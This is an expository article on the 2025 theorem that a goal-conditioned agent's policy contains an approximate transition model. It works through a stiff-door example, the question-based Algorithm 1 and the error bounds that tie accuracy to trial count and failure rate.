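# Recovering environment transition models from the choices of goal-conditioned agents

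## The question and the formal setting

A transition model gives the probability of every possible next state for each state of an environment and each action an agent can take there. This is enough to simulate the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an approximate transition model can be recovered solely from the choices of an agent that succeeds often enough at long tasks. The procedure is to give the agent a series of goals and record its first action for each. It works however the agent learned and doesn't require looking inside it.

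The proof bears on whether an agent can be good at many long tasks without having learned how its environment works, a question that researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have argued over for decades.

### The dispute and the 2025 answer

The best-known argument for "yes" comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. He divided their control into parallel activities, each connected directly to the world through sensing and acting, whereas the usual design had modules that passed descriptions of the world to one another. The associated slogan is that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look at the door has little need for a stored description of it. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*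 quotes his later remark that critics often accused the paper of "advocating absolutely no representation", but he seems to have had a narrower target, the objective inventory of tracked and labelled things that traditional AI took for granted.

Machine learning has its own version of the disagreement. A model-based agent learns a transition model and plans with it. A model-free agent learns directly what to do in each situation, and no part of it is designed to predict what happens next. The conference poster for *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, lists the benefits of a model as formal planning, learning from less data, transfer to new tasks, and safety. It also lists two drawbacks: planning takes computation at the time of acting, and a complicated real environment can be prohibitively hard to model. A planner is also limited by the quality of its model.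 Meanwhile, model-free systems for controlling robots, such as RT-2, PaLM-E and π0, have become highly competent, which seems to support Brooks.

Training a system without an explicit model does not ensure that it has no model, because it may have learned one implicitly. Richens and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered the positions on a game board from the internal activations of a network that nobody had trained to track the board. But each of these findings concerns a single network, and none shows that the network had to have a model.

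That requires a theorem, and the older one that people usually quote is weak. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues read the result as showing that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the disorder of its environment must act deterministically. A rule that prescribes the same action in every state would count as a "model" in this sense, but nobody could use it to predict anything. A closer forerunner, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), shows that an agent able to cope with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The 2025 paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals.

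Its answer to the old question is "no", under conditions described in the rest of this section. Model-free training may still succeed, but if it does so across a wide enough range of long tasks, the agent's behaviour already contains the information that a transition model would.

The paper is titled *General agents need world models* in the preprint and the conference proceedings of July 2025, and *General agents contain world models* in the version of October 2025. The proceedings list Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), while the preprint names Alexis Bellot as a fourth author. "Contain" fits the theorem better, because "need" suggests that the agent consults a model in order to act. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, and that they have not shown what, if anything, the agent uses it for.

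The result also completes a set of three problems, two of which were already familiar. Planning derives a policy, or rule for what to do, from the transition model and a goal. For example, if a robot's goal is to open a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes, a planner computes when the robot should push. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the transition model. Someone who knows how the door behaves and sees the robot pushing it infers that the robot is trying to get through. Richens and colleagues infer the transition model from the policy and the goal. Someone who has given the robot a goal and sees which way of achieving it the robot picks infers that the door opens on 30% of pushes.

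One environment is in general not enough to determine an agent's goal, and Richens and colleagues point out that one goal is likewise not enough to determine an environment. A robot whose only task is to open the door will push whether the door opens on 30% of pushes or on 60%. Recovering the environment therefore requires many goals and a questioner who can choose them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes less access, with an observer who sees the agent's behaviour but does not choose its goals.

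### Environments and policies

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each of which is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, without the reward and discount factor. The goals are specified separately from the environment.

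The door makes a very small example. It has two states, shut and open, and the robot has two actions, push and wait. A push on the shut door opens it with probability 0.3. An open door swings shut of its own accord, with probability 0.5 at each step (an arbitrary figure) whatever the robot does, so the robot always gets another try. The whole transition model then fits in four rows:

| State now | Action | Chance of "shut" next | Chance of "open" next |
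|---|---|---|---|
| shut | push | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| shut | wait | 1 | 0 |
| open | push | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| open | wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Richens and colleagues call any approximation of such a table a world model if every entry is within a known distance of the true value. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the term is also used for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can be regarded as containing an implicit model. The definition here is also stricter than the one behind the board-game experiments, which recovered a description of the current state, whereas a transition model gives the probabilities of the next state. It only has to predict one step ahead, because in a Markov environment one-step predictions can be chained to simulate any course of action for any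 length of time.

A policy takes the history so far (the states the environment has passed through and the actions the agent took) and returns an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a stated goal, so the same robot at the same door may push for one goal and wait for another. In the theorem, an agent is any goal-conditioned policy. The policy takes the history because many of the goals below require the agent to keep count. For example, a robot that must push the shut door exactly three times needs to know how often it has already pushed. A policy that uses only the current state and the goal, called Markovian, also fits the definition.

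A policy is deterministic if it returns a single action for each history and goal, and random (or stochastic) if it returns probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws. The 2025 proof covers only deterministic policies. This restriction matters because random policies are common in current practice. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) lists widely used learning algorithms that produce them.

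### Goals

For goals, Richens and colleagues borrow from linear temporal logic, a notation in which computer scientists state what should happen in what order. The simplest goal names a set of acceptable combinations of state and action, together with one of three time operators:

- now (⊤): the combination must hold at the current step;
- next (◯): it must hold at the following step;
- eventually (◇): it must hold at some step, however late.

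The full logic can express more than this, but Richens and colleagues deliberately left out deadlines such as "in precisely three steps", which would require more control over the environment than one can expect of an agent in general.

Goals combine in two ways. Angle brackets put sub-goals in sequence, so ⟨φ₁, φ₂, φ₃⟩ requires φ₁, then φ₂, then φ₃. The symbol ∨ ("or") joins alternatives, and achieving any one of them is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

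The depth of a goal, written n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Its width is the number of alternative sequences that "or" joins together.

Richens and colleagues define sequences of sub-goals by first occurrence. Take the goal "eventually push the shut door, and at the next step find it open". The first time the robot pushes the shut door, that sub-goal is complete and the next one is due at once. If the door stays shut, the robot has failed the whole sequence. Its best possible chance of success is therefore 0.3, which is the table entry someone might want to know. The construction depends on this rule, because if the robot could keep pushing until the door opened, it would eventually succeed with probability 1, and its chance of success would not depend on the 0.3.

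With these pieces one can write down a goal that makes the robot take sides. Suppose the door is standing open at the start, and give the robot this goal:

⟨ ⊤[A = push], ◇[S = shut, A = push], ◯[S = shut] ⟩ ∨ ⟨ ⊤[A = wait], ◇[S = shut, A = push], ◯[S = open] ⟩

Here A is the action and S is the state. The goal is met if the robot pushes now and the shut door does not open when next pushed, or if the robot waits now and the shut door opens when next pushed. The robot's first action does not affect how stiff the door is. It only signals which outcome the robot needs in order to succeed.

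A goal like this is called an either-or goal, because an agent can meet it by either of two incompatible courses of action. The agent's first action shows which course it has chosen. The example has width 2, and its depth is 3 because each sequence has three sub-goals: the signal, the push and the outcome.

Longer versions repeat the push and the outcome. With N trials of the tested action, the robot commits itself to one of two claims, "the door will open at most k times in N pushes" or "it will open more than k times", for some threshold k that the questioner sets. Each trial adds two sub-goals to the one for the signal, so N trials make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Two trials give depth 5, and ten give depth 21. (The papers often write n for the number of trials as well as for the depth, and a reader comparing their formulas has to convert.)

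The width grows much faster than the depth. "At most one opening in two pushes" covers three possible orders of events (no opening, an opening on the first push only, and an opening on the second push only), and each order needs its own sequence. "More than one" covers the remaining order, an opening on both pushes. The two sides of an either-or goal with N trials together contain all 2^N orders, so a single goal with ten trials has 1,024 sequences.

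### What counts as doing well enough

No agent can be certain of success when doors open at random, so the standard of competence has to be relative to what is achievable. Write Pr(ψ | π, s₀) for the chance that an agent with policy π meets goal ψ when it starts from state s₀. The agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

Pr(ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) · max Pr(ψ | π′, s₀),

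where the maximum runs over all possible policies π′. The agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve, and this must hold for each goal separately. Many authors call δ a regret bound, regret being the usual word in reinforcement learning for how far an agent falls short of the optimum. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal on every goal up to that depth. With δ = 1 the condition requires nothing whatever.

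For the example goal above, a robot that begins with "push" to signal "stays shut" succeeds with probability 0.7, and one that begins with "wait" to signal "opens" succeeds with probability 0.3. The best achievable probability is therefore 0.7. A robot with failure rate δ = 0.1 must reach at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it must begin with "push". A robot that began with "wait" would fall short of the best by the fraction 1 − 0.3/0.7, or about 0.57. So someone who knows that the robot's failure rate is below 0.57 and sees it wait can conclude that the door opens on more than 30% of pushes.

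The same numbers show why random policies are a problem. A robot that chooses its first action by tossing a coin succeeds with probability 0.5, a shortfall of about 0.29. If the permitted failure rate is 0.3, the robot passes on this goal, but an observer can learn nothing about the door from its first action.

The condition is mild in that it concerns only competence. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has consistent preferences, maximises anything, or has any particular architecture or training. The shortfall is also measured relative to the best policy, so an agent is not penalised merely because a goal is hard. If the best policy succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent that succeeds one time in two hundred has a shortfall of only 0.5.

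In another way, the condition is severe, because it bounds the agent's worst case over all goals up to the given depth. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. If the agent never succeeds on one achievable goal, δ is 1 and the condition no longer constrains the agent, however good it is at everything else. Most real systems probably fail this way on at least one goal. However, Richens and colleagues note that their argument uses only a small family of either-or goals, although they state the theorem for all goals. Average regret is also a more lenient measure. It averages the same shortfall over a set of goals, so an agent can fail completely on some of them and still score well. The 2025 theorem does not use average regret, but the simulation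 that accompanied the theorem does, and so does Nayebi's later proof.

### The assumptions and the theorem

Richens and colleagues assume the following:

- The environment is finite: it has a limited number of states and actions.
- It is stationary, meaning that the transition probabilities do not drift over time. The door does not loosen with use.
- It is communicating: from every state the agent can reach every other by some sequence of actions, with a probability above zero.
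- The agent observes the state fully. The robot always sees whether the door is open or shut.
- There are at least two actions, since an agent with only one has nothing to choose.
- The policy is deterministic.

The door satisfies the first five assumptions, and the sixth depends on how the robot works. The paper uses "irreducible" in its main text and "communicating" in its appendix, but it explains both terms the same way, and the 2026 papers use "communicating". The third assumption is the one that real environments most obviously break. If the robot could snap the door off its hinges, it could not return to the earlier state, and no further trials would be possible. A later section covers what goes wrong when an environment fails one of these assumptions.

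The theorem states that if an agent keeps its failure rate below 1 on every goal up to some depth greater than 1, then its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability in the environment. The estimate's error has a guaranteed limit, which tightens as the agent fails less or as the depth grows. The estimate is of the environment's actual probabilities, regardless of what the agent "believes" them to be. Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by giving a procedure that computes the estimate using only the agent's first action on each of a series of either-or goals.

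## The proof by construction: how choices reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues call this procedure Algorithm 1, and anyone who can give the agent goals can follow it. The questioner shifts the threshold of an either-or goal one step at a time until the agent switches from one option to the other. The threshold at which it switches reveals the probability of a transition.

### The procedure

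Algorithm 1 recovers one entry of the transition table at a time. The questioner picks a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, and wants to know p, the chance that a in s leads to s′. A trial means taking a in s. The trial is a success if the next state is s′ and a failure if it is anything else. For the stiff door, a trial is a push on the shut door, a success is an opening, and p is 0.3. The questioner also settles on a number of trials N and on some second action b. The steps are then:

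1. Set the threshold k to 0.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal: take a now and then get at most k successes in N trials, or take b now and then get more than k successes in N trials.
3. Record the agent's first action and ignore whatever it does afterwards.
4. If the first action was b, add 1 to k and go back to step 2. If it was a, stop. The current threshold is the switching point k*.
5. Divide k* by N to get an estimate of p.

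The first action is only a marker, like the signal in the earlier example. Richens and colleagues use the tested action as one of the markers, so at the door "push" stands for "few openings" and "wait" stands for "many openings". This is a little confusing, because a reader may take the marker push for one of the trials. As before, the door stands open at the start, which keeps the two apart. (With a shut door it would make no difference to the odds whether the marker push counted as the first of the N trials.)

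At k = 0 the robot must choose between (a) "the door will never open in N pushes" and (b) "it will open at least once". Each time the questioner raises k, a becomes easier to satisfy and b becomes harder. At k = N, a cannot fail and b is impossible, since no door opens more than N times in N pushes. So the robot must switch from b to a at some k, unless it chose a at k = 0.

An agent with more than two actions could also take neither marker. It would then be certain to fail, while one of the two claims always has at least an even chance. Any agent with a failure rate below 1 must therefore take one of the markers.

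To fill in the whole table, the questioner repeats the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′ in which s′ differs from s, because the lemma that gives the odds requires this. Each row of the table adds up to 1, so the chance of staying in s is 1 minus the sum of the other entries in the row. The door example needs four runs, one for each row.

### Why the odds depend on p alone

An optimal agent takes the marker that goes with the more achievable claim. This choice reveals p only if the best achievable chance of each claim depends on p and nothing else in the environment. That condition may not hold, because the agent has to return to s after each trial. If returning from an open door were harder than returning from one that had stayed shut, the claim "few openings" would have an advantage unrelated to the door's stiffness, and the agent's choice would reflect both the stiffness and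 the difficulty of returning.

The first of six lemmas removes this worry by showing that the agent can always return to the target state s. The proof starts from s and attaches every state from which some action can lead directly to it. It then attaches every state from which some action can lead to one of those, and continues until no states remain. This process reaches every state because the environment is finite and communicating. Every state then has a path to s, which the agent follows by taking the action most likely to lead to the next state on the path. If it lands somewhere else, it follows the path from there. Each attempt has some chance of working and the goal sets no deadline, so the agent eventually reaches s with probability 1. The robot at the door only has to wait for the door to swing shut, and the chance that an open door has not shut within ten steps is about one in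 a thousand.

The lack of a deadline matters here. Cifuentes warns that his extension of the theorem might be false if the agent also had to be quick. The length of the way back would then affect the odds.

The proof must still show that no other policy can do better than this. Checking every possible policy in an arbitrary environment is infeasible, so Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that always returns the agent to s immediately, from any state. Adding an action cannot lower the best achievable chance of success, because the agent is free to ignore it (Lemma 2). The best chance with the action is therefore an upper bound on the best chance without it.

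With the button, the best policy is easy to see. The goal dictates the first action, and it dictates taking a whenever the agent is in s and a trial is due. The agent's only freedom lies in how it gets back, and nothing beats a button that always works. Three more lemmas do the bookkeeping for a fixed order of successes and failures:

- taking the right marker costs nothing (Lemma 5);
- a return that is certain to happen multiplies the chance of success by 1, so it drops out of the calculation (Lemma 3);
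- each outcome multiplies it by p if the order calls for a success and by 1 − p if it calls for a failure (Lemma 4).

An order with r successes in N trials therefore has probability p^r (1 − p)^(N − r). "Open, shut, shut" at the stiff door has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147.

Richens and colleagues then remove the button. The agent in the real environment can instead walk back to s by the method of the first lemma. This may take a long time, but it also works with probability 1, so it achieves exactly the same chance as the agent with the button. The real agent can therefore reach the ceiling, and the button is only a device for proving this.

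The last step is to add the chances of all the orders that a claim such as "at most k successes" covers. The sum is exact because only one of the orders can happen and a single policy (take the marker, then keep returning to s and taking a) is best for every order. When alternatives require different policies, the best chance of achieving at least one of them can be smaller than the sum of their separate best chances. With two pushes, "at most one opening" has probability 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.91, and "more than one" has the remaining 0.09.

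For N trials, the chance of exactly r successes is the binomial formula (Lemma 6):

P(X = r) = [N! / (r! (N − r)!)] · p^r · (1 − p)^(N − r)

Here X is the number of successes. The same formula gives the chance of r heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The best achievable chance of the first claim is P(X ≤ k), and that of the second is P(X > k). Statisticians call such sums binomial tails. They depend only on N, k and p, and not on the size of the environment, the distance back to s or the other transition probabilities. The questioner knows N and k.

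### The switching point at the door

An optimal agent takes a as soon as P(X ≤ k) is at least one half. The smallest k for which this happens is the median of the binomial distribution, the number that the count of successes is about equally likely to fall above or below. So the switching point of an optimal agent is the median. (An exact tie is the one exception, because both markers are then equally good and the agent may switch one step later.)

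For the stiff door with ten pushes, the odds are as follows:

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | wait |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | wait |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | push |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | push |

An optimal robot waits at thresholds 0, 1 and 2 and pushes at 3, so k* = 3 and k*/N = 0.3, which equals the true probability.

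That is partly luck, because the robot would also have switched at 3 if p had been anything between about 0.259 and 0.355. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a door that opens on 27% of pushes from one that opens on 34%. The median of a binomial distribution always lies within 1 of its mean, Np, so for an optimal agent k*/N lies within 1/N of p, a bound that shrinks as N grows. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which adds a second source of error.

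In their informal overview of the proof, Richens and colleagues give the median number of successes as p(N + 1), rounded down. That is the formula for the most likely number of successes, which can differ from the median. For a door with p = 0.27 and ten pushes, the formula gives 2, but the median is 3. The full proof does not rely on the formula, so the theorem is unaffected.

Richens and colleagues estimate the probability as k*/N for the error bound that holds for every N and every failure rate below 1, and as (k* − 1/2)/N for the sharper approximate bound that applies when N is large and the failure rate is small. The derivation of the sharper bound places k* between just below Np and just above Np + 1, so subtracting one half centres the possible estimates on p.

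For the door, the second version gives 0.25, which is worse than the first version's estimate. If the door opened on 25% of pushes, an optimal robot would switch before 3, because "at most two openings" would already have a chance of 0.526 and the robot would push at k = 2. The two versions differ by only 1/(2N), though, which is 0.05 for ten trials and 0.0005 for a thousand.

The printed pseudocode differs from the proof. It starts at k = 1 instead of k = 0, and it returns the version of the estimate with the half subtracted. This matters for transitions that never happen. Waiting in front of the shut door never opens it, so an optimal robot accepts "at most 0 openings" straight away. The proof then gives k* = 0 and an estimate of exactly 0, but the pseudocode cannot return a switching point below 1, so its estimate is 0.05. Starting at 0 and still subtracting the half would give −0.05,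 which is no better. The simplest fix is to start at 0 and use k*/N.

### The number and length of the questions

Raising k one step at a time takes at most N queries for one transition, because the answer at k = N is known in advance. Richens and colleagues mention that a binary search is much faster. The questioner starts near the middle and halves the range of possible switching points with each answer. At the door, the questioner might ask at k = 5 (the robot pushes), then at k = 2 (it waits), then at k = 3 (it pushes), which takes three queries instead of four. The saving grows quickly with N. With N = 1,000, the step-by-step search would need 301 queries for the same door, and the binary search needs about ten.

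An imperfect agent can go back and forth between the markers near the median, so the binary search may find a later switch than the first. The proof still works because it uses only the two answers on either side of a switch.

Estimating one transition therefore takes a modest number of queries, although large environments have a great many transitions. Each query gets long as the number of trials N grows, because the goal has to list all 2^N sequences of successes and failures.

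For the door at k = 3, the "push" side contains 176 orders and the "wait" side contains 848. Each order is a sequence of 21 sub-goals, so the complete goal contains 21,504 sub-goals. With a hundred trials, there would be more than 10^30 orders, too many to write down. As printed, Algorithm 1 is therefore a tool for proving a theorem. Running it for more than a few trials would require either an agent that accepts a shorthand such as "at most k times" or a different family of goals. Richens and colleagues used simpler goals in their simulation, and Cifuentes later found a proof that needs only two sequences per goal.

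The figures of 176 and 848 also show that the agent cannot succeed by looking at the goal alone. The "push" side at k = 3 contains only about a sixth of the orders but has a 65% chance of success, because orders with few openings are much more likely at a stiff door. A robot that only counted the orders on each side would keep waiting until k = 5, which is right for a door that opens half the time but not for this one.

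### Where the information comes from

The questioner gives the policy a starting state and a goal and reads off one action, without ever watching the door. The goal describes ten pushes, but the robot never has to carry them out. If the policy is a computer program, the whole procedure can be run without a door.

Richens and colleagues describe Algorithm 1 as "unsupervised and universal" on their conference poster. It is unsupervised because the policy is its only source of data, and universal because the same steps work for every agent and environment that satisfy the assumptions.

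The argument depends mainly on the first property. If a questioner who has never seen the door arrives at 0.3, that number must have come from the policy. Other ways of looking for a model inside an agent are less conclusive. A common one is to train a probe, a small program that translates a network's internal activations into facts about its environment. This usually requires labelled examples, and Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the probe or in the two together.

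An optimal agent's answers are also free of sampling noise. Someone who watched ten pushes would see exactly three openings only about 27% of the time, but an optimal robot switches at 3 every time the questioner repeats the procedure.

The questioner also needs a list of states and actions for stating the goals, and a reason to think that the agent is competent. Competence matters because Algorithm 1 produces a number for any deterministic policy, even a poor one. For example, a robot that begins every task with "push" has a switching point of 0, so the output implies that its door never opens. The number is an estimate of p only if the agent is good at these goals.

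### Is the agent simply being asked for the probability?

The either-or goals are like bets. A robot that must stake its success on either "at most three openings in ten" or "more than three" is in effect answering a question about the chance that the door opens. A sceptic might therefore say that the theorem's conclusion, that the agent knows the odds, only restates its assumption that the agent is good at betting on transitions.

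Economists and psychologists have long used choices between bets to measure what people believe. Of these methods, the closest to Algorithm 1 is one tested by Baillon (2008) in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*. Two events are exchangeable for a person if she does not mind swapping what she would receive under one for what she would receive under the other. She must then consider them equally likely, and if exactly one of them has to happen, she must give each a probability of one half. The switching point in Algorithm 1 marks the same kind of even split. With whole numbers of openings the split is rarely exact, so the questioner finds the two thresholds on either side of it.

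Another version varies the prize instead of the event. A blog post by kosti, *Turns out general agents contain world models*, gives the example of a fair ten-sided die. One bet pays $50 if the die shows a 1, and the other pays a smaller amount if it shows anything else. Suppose a player switches from the first bet to the second when the smaller prize reaches $10. Her choices fit a belief that a 1 comes up one time in six, since 50 × 1/6 equals 10 × 5/6, although the true chance is one in ten.

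In this version, the switch also depends on how the player feels about money and risk. Baillon's method avoids one known distortion of this kind, people's preference for betting on events when they know something about how those events come about. With the either-or goals, differences in stakes can't distort the choice because both sides offer the same prize, success at the goal.

The die example also shows the main difference between the theorem and these methods. The player's bets revealed her belief, which was wrong. These methods assume that people bet according to their beliefs, and they recover those beliefs whether or not they are true. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds in the actual environment, and they recover the actual probability. A robot convinced that the stiff door opens half the time would still wait at k = 4. It would succeed with probability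 0.150 when 0.850 was available, a shortfall of 82%. If its failure rate is known to be lower than that, it cannot be acting on that belief. Richens and colleagues add that if one assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Used this way, the algorithm would be a method of eliciting beliefs.

The proof starts from competence at the bets and derives knowledge of p. The sceptic is right that this step is short, but the premise doesn't already assume the conclusion. Competence here means only how often the agent succeeds, so a follower of Brooks could accept the premise without conceding that the agent represents anything.

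Suppose that one door opens on 30% of pushes and another on 60%, and that the robot is given the goal with ten trials and k = 4 at each. It should push at the first door, where the chance of at most four openings is 0.850, and wait at the second, where that chance is only 0.166. A policy that starts with the same action at both doors must fall at least 80% short of the best policy's chance of success at one of them. A robot with a lower failure rate at both must therefore respond to the difference between the doors, and that response carries information about p, however the robot acquired it. Algorithm 1 repeats this comparison at every threshold to narrow p to a small range.

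A sceptic can more reasonably ask why a capable agent should be good at these goals in particular. Cifuentes observes that the goals depend on the world only through the one probability being tested, and that in his version of the proof all the reasoning happens at the first step. A robot could be very good at getting through doors and still be bad at judging whether a door will open more than four times in ten.

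The goal of maximising a reward reveals much less about the environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of a theorem about reward-maximising agents, treats this as the more conventional kind of goal in AI theory. It considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities and then learns the optimal policy for a given reward. Nearly every environment has exactly one optimal action in each state, so the observer learns only one choice per state. With m actions, this is log₂ m bits per state, or 2 bits in total for a typical environment with two states and two actions. In general, no finite number of bits can specify an exact transition probability, because it is a real number.

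Richens and colleagues reply that their either-or goals are probably one of many sets of tasks that would work, although they have not shown how far this extends. Their maintenance robot, which must either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, faces a similar choice, since the better option depends on how likely each is to succeed. But one such choice yields only a single inequality between two probabilities. Estimating a probability requires a series of choices with a varying threshold, and everyday tasks do not usually come in such a series.

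Recovering one entry of the table requires the agent to be competent only at the roughly N goals that test that entry. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) builds on this idea. It argues that an agent in a big world generally can't be competent at every goal, and proves that competence at a small, checkable set of goals is enough to certify the corresponding transitions.

However, an examiner who tested the robot's competence by having it attempt the either-or goals many times would see it push the door hundreds of times, and could simply count how often the door opened. In practice, the examiner would learn something new from Algorithm 1 only if the evidence of competence came from elsewhere, such as a long record of success at similar tasks. The theorem does not depend on such evidence, because it applies only to agents that are in fact competent, whether or not anyone has checked.

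## The error bound: how competence and goal depth fix the accuracy

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues, their Theorem 1, limits how far an imperfect agent's early or late switch can throw off the estimate. Write p̂ for the estimate k*/N of the true probability p. If the agent has failure rate δ on every goal up to depth n, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Since n = 2N + 1 for a goal with N trials, the bound becomes

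|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

(An even depth leaves room for no more trials than the odd depth just below it, so the first form is best read at odd depths.)

The second form depends on trials and competence only through the product N(1 − δ), so more trials can make up for lower competence. An agent that reaches 10% of the best achievable chance needs five times as many trials as one that reaches 50%, for the same guaranteed accuracy. Because of the square root, halving the error bound takes four times as many trials. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a door that opens half the time and zero for a door that always opens or never does.

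### From a choice to a distance

The best achievable chances of the two claims at threshold k are the binomial tails P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). An agent that takes marker a has given up the claim "more than k", so its chance of success cannot exceed P(X ≤ k), however well it acts afterwards. Its failure rate requires it to reach at least (1 − δ) times the better of the two chances. Taking a therefore shows that

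P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(X > k),

and taking b shows the same inequality with the two sides exchanged.

At the switching point the questioner has one inequality of each kind. The agent took b at k* − 1 and a at k*. Since P(X ≤ k*) and P(X > k*) add up to 1, the answer at k* rearranges to

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The answer at k* − 1 was a bet on "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "k* or more", so it gives

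P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

If the agent takes a at k = 0, there is no earlier answer, but the second inequality still holds because X cannot be negative.

For an optimal agent, the fraction on the right is 1/2, and the two inequalities together define the median. The fraction falls to 1/3 for δ = 0.5 and 1/11 for δ = 0.9. An imperfect agent's switching point can therefore lie away from the median, but at least this fraction of the probability must still lie on each side of it.

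The last step turns that share into a distance. The number of successes has mean Np and standard deviation σ = √(Np(1 − p)), the usual measure of how widely the count scatters around its mean. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality says that for any distribution at all, the chance of a result t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit holds below the mean. Suppose k* lies t standard deviations above the mean. Then

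(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k*) ≤ 1/(1 + t²),

which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The switching point is therefore within σ/√(1 − δ) of Np, and dividing by N gives the theorem.

### The door in numbers

In the stiff door example with p = 0.3, ten pushes and a failure rate of 0.5, the robot must wait at k = 1, because the chance of at most one opening is 0.149, far less than half the 0.851 chance of more than one. At k = 4 it must push, because the chance of at most four openings is 0.850, against 0.150 for more than four. The robot may do either at k = 2, where the chances are 0.383 and 0.617, and at k = 3, where they are 0.650 and 0.350, because the smaller chance is more than half the larger. It may therefore switch from waiting to pushing at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for p.

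The theorem bounds the error at 0.205 here, but the largest error that can occur is 0.1. The next table compares the bound with the switching points that the binomial odds allow.

| Failure rate δ | Trials N (depth) | Guaranteed error | Possible switching points | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 (21) | 0.205 | 2 to 4 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 100 (201) | 0.065 | 28 to 32 | 0.020 |
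| 0.5 | 1,000 (2,001) | 0.020 | 294 to 306 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 10 (21) | 0.458 | 1 to 5 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 100 (201) | 0.145 | 24 to 36 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 (2,001) | 0.046 | 281 to 319 | 0.019 |

The guaranteed error depends on p, so a questioner who does not know p cannot compute it directly. The questioner can instead replace p(1 − p) with its largest value, 1/4. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 for any door then takes 5,000 trials if δ = 0.5 and 25,000 if δ = 0.9.

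Another approach is to find the values of p compatible with the switching point. If the robot with δ = 0.5 switches at 3 in ten trials, the theorem allows any p from about 0.14 to 0.52. Using the exact binomial odds narrows this to between about 0.20 and 0.42. Either way, we can conclude little more from ten trials with a mediocre robot than that the door is somewhat stiff.

### Why a high failure rate still suffices

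For any fixed δ below 1, even 0.99, the error bound goes to zero as N grows. This includes a robot with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves long goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned a highly accurate model.

This happens because a bad bet becomes much worse as the number of trials grows. For example, the claim that the stiff door will open on more than 40% of pushes has a 0.150 chance of being true over ten pushes, about 0.0125 over a hundred, and less than one in ten billion over a thousand. A robot with δ = 0.9 can make this bet at ten trials, where its chance of success is 82% below the best available. At a hundred trials the shortfall is almost 99%, which exceeds the 90% that δ permits. As the number of trials grows, the observed share of openings approaches 30%, so the chance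 that it differs from 30% by more than any fixed amount approaches zero. Eventually, even a robot with δ close to 1 cannot bet on such a difference without exceeding its permitted failure rate.

The table above also shows that the general bound is loose. This is because it uses the Chebyshev inequality, which must hold for every distribution, including those with a lot of probability far from the mean. With many trials, the binomial distribution is close to the normal distribution, whose tails shrink much faster than the inequality requires. The following table compares how far from the mean the switching point may lie.

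| Failure rate δ | Least probability on each side | Limit from Chebyshev | Limit from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 standard deviation | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 3.16 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10 | 2.33 |

A robot that achieves only a tenth of what is possible still stays within about 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, less than half the distance the theorem allows. At δ = 0.99, the theorem overstates the distance by a factor of more than four. Cifuentes's later proof, which covers random policies, instead uses an inequality with exponentially shrinking tails, and his bound depends on δ only through a logarithm.

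### A sharper rate for good agents

The sharper bound of Richens and colleagues uses the estimate (k* − 1/2)/N. For small δ and deep goals, it limits the error to order δ/√n + 1/n.

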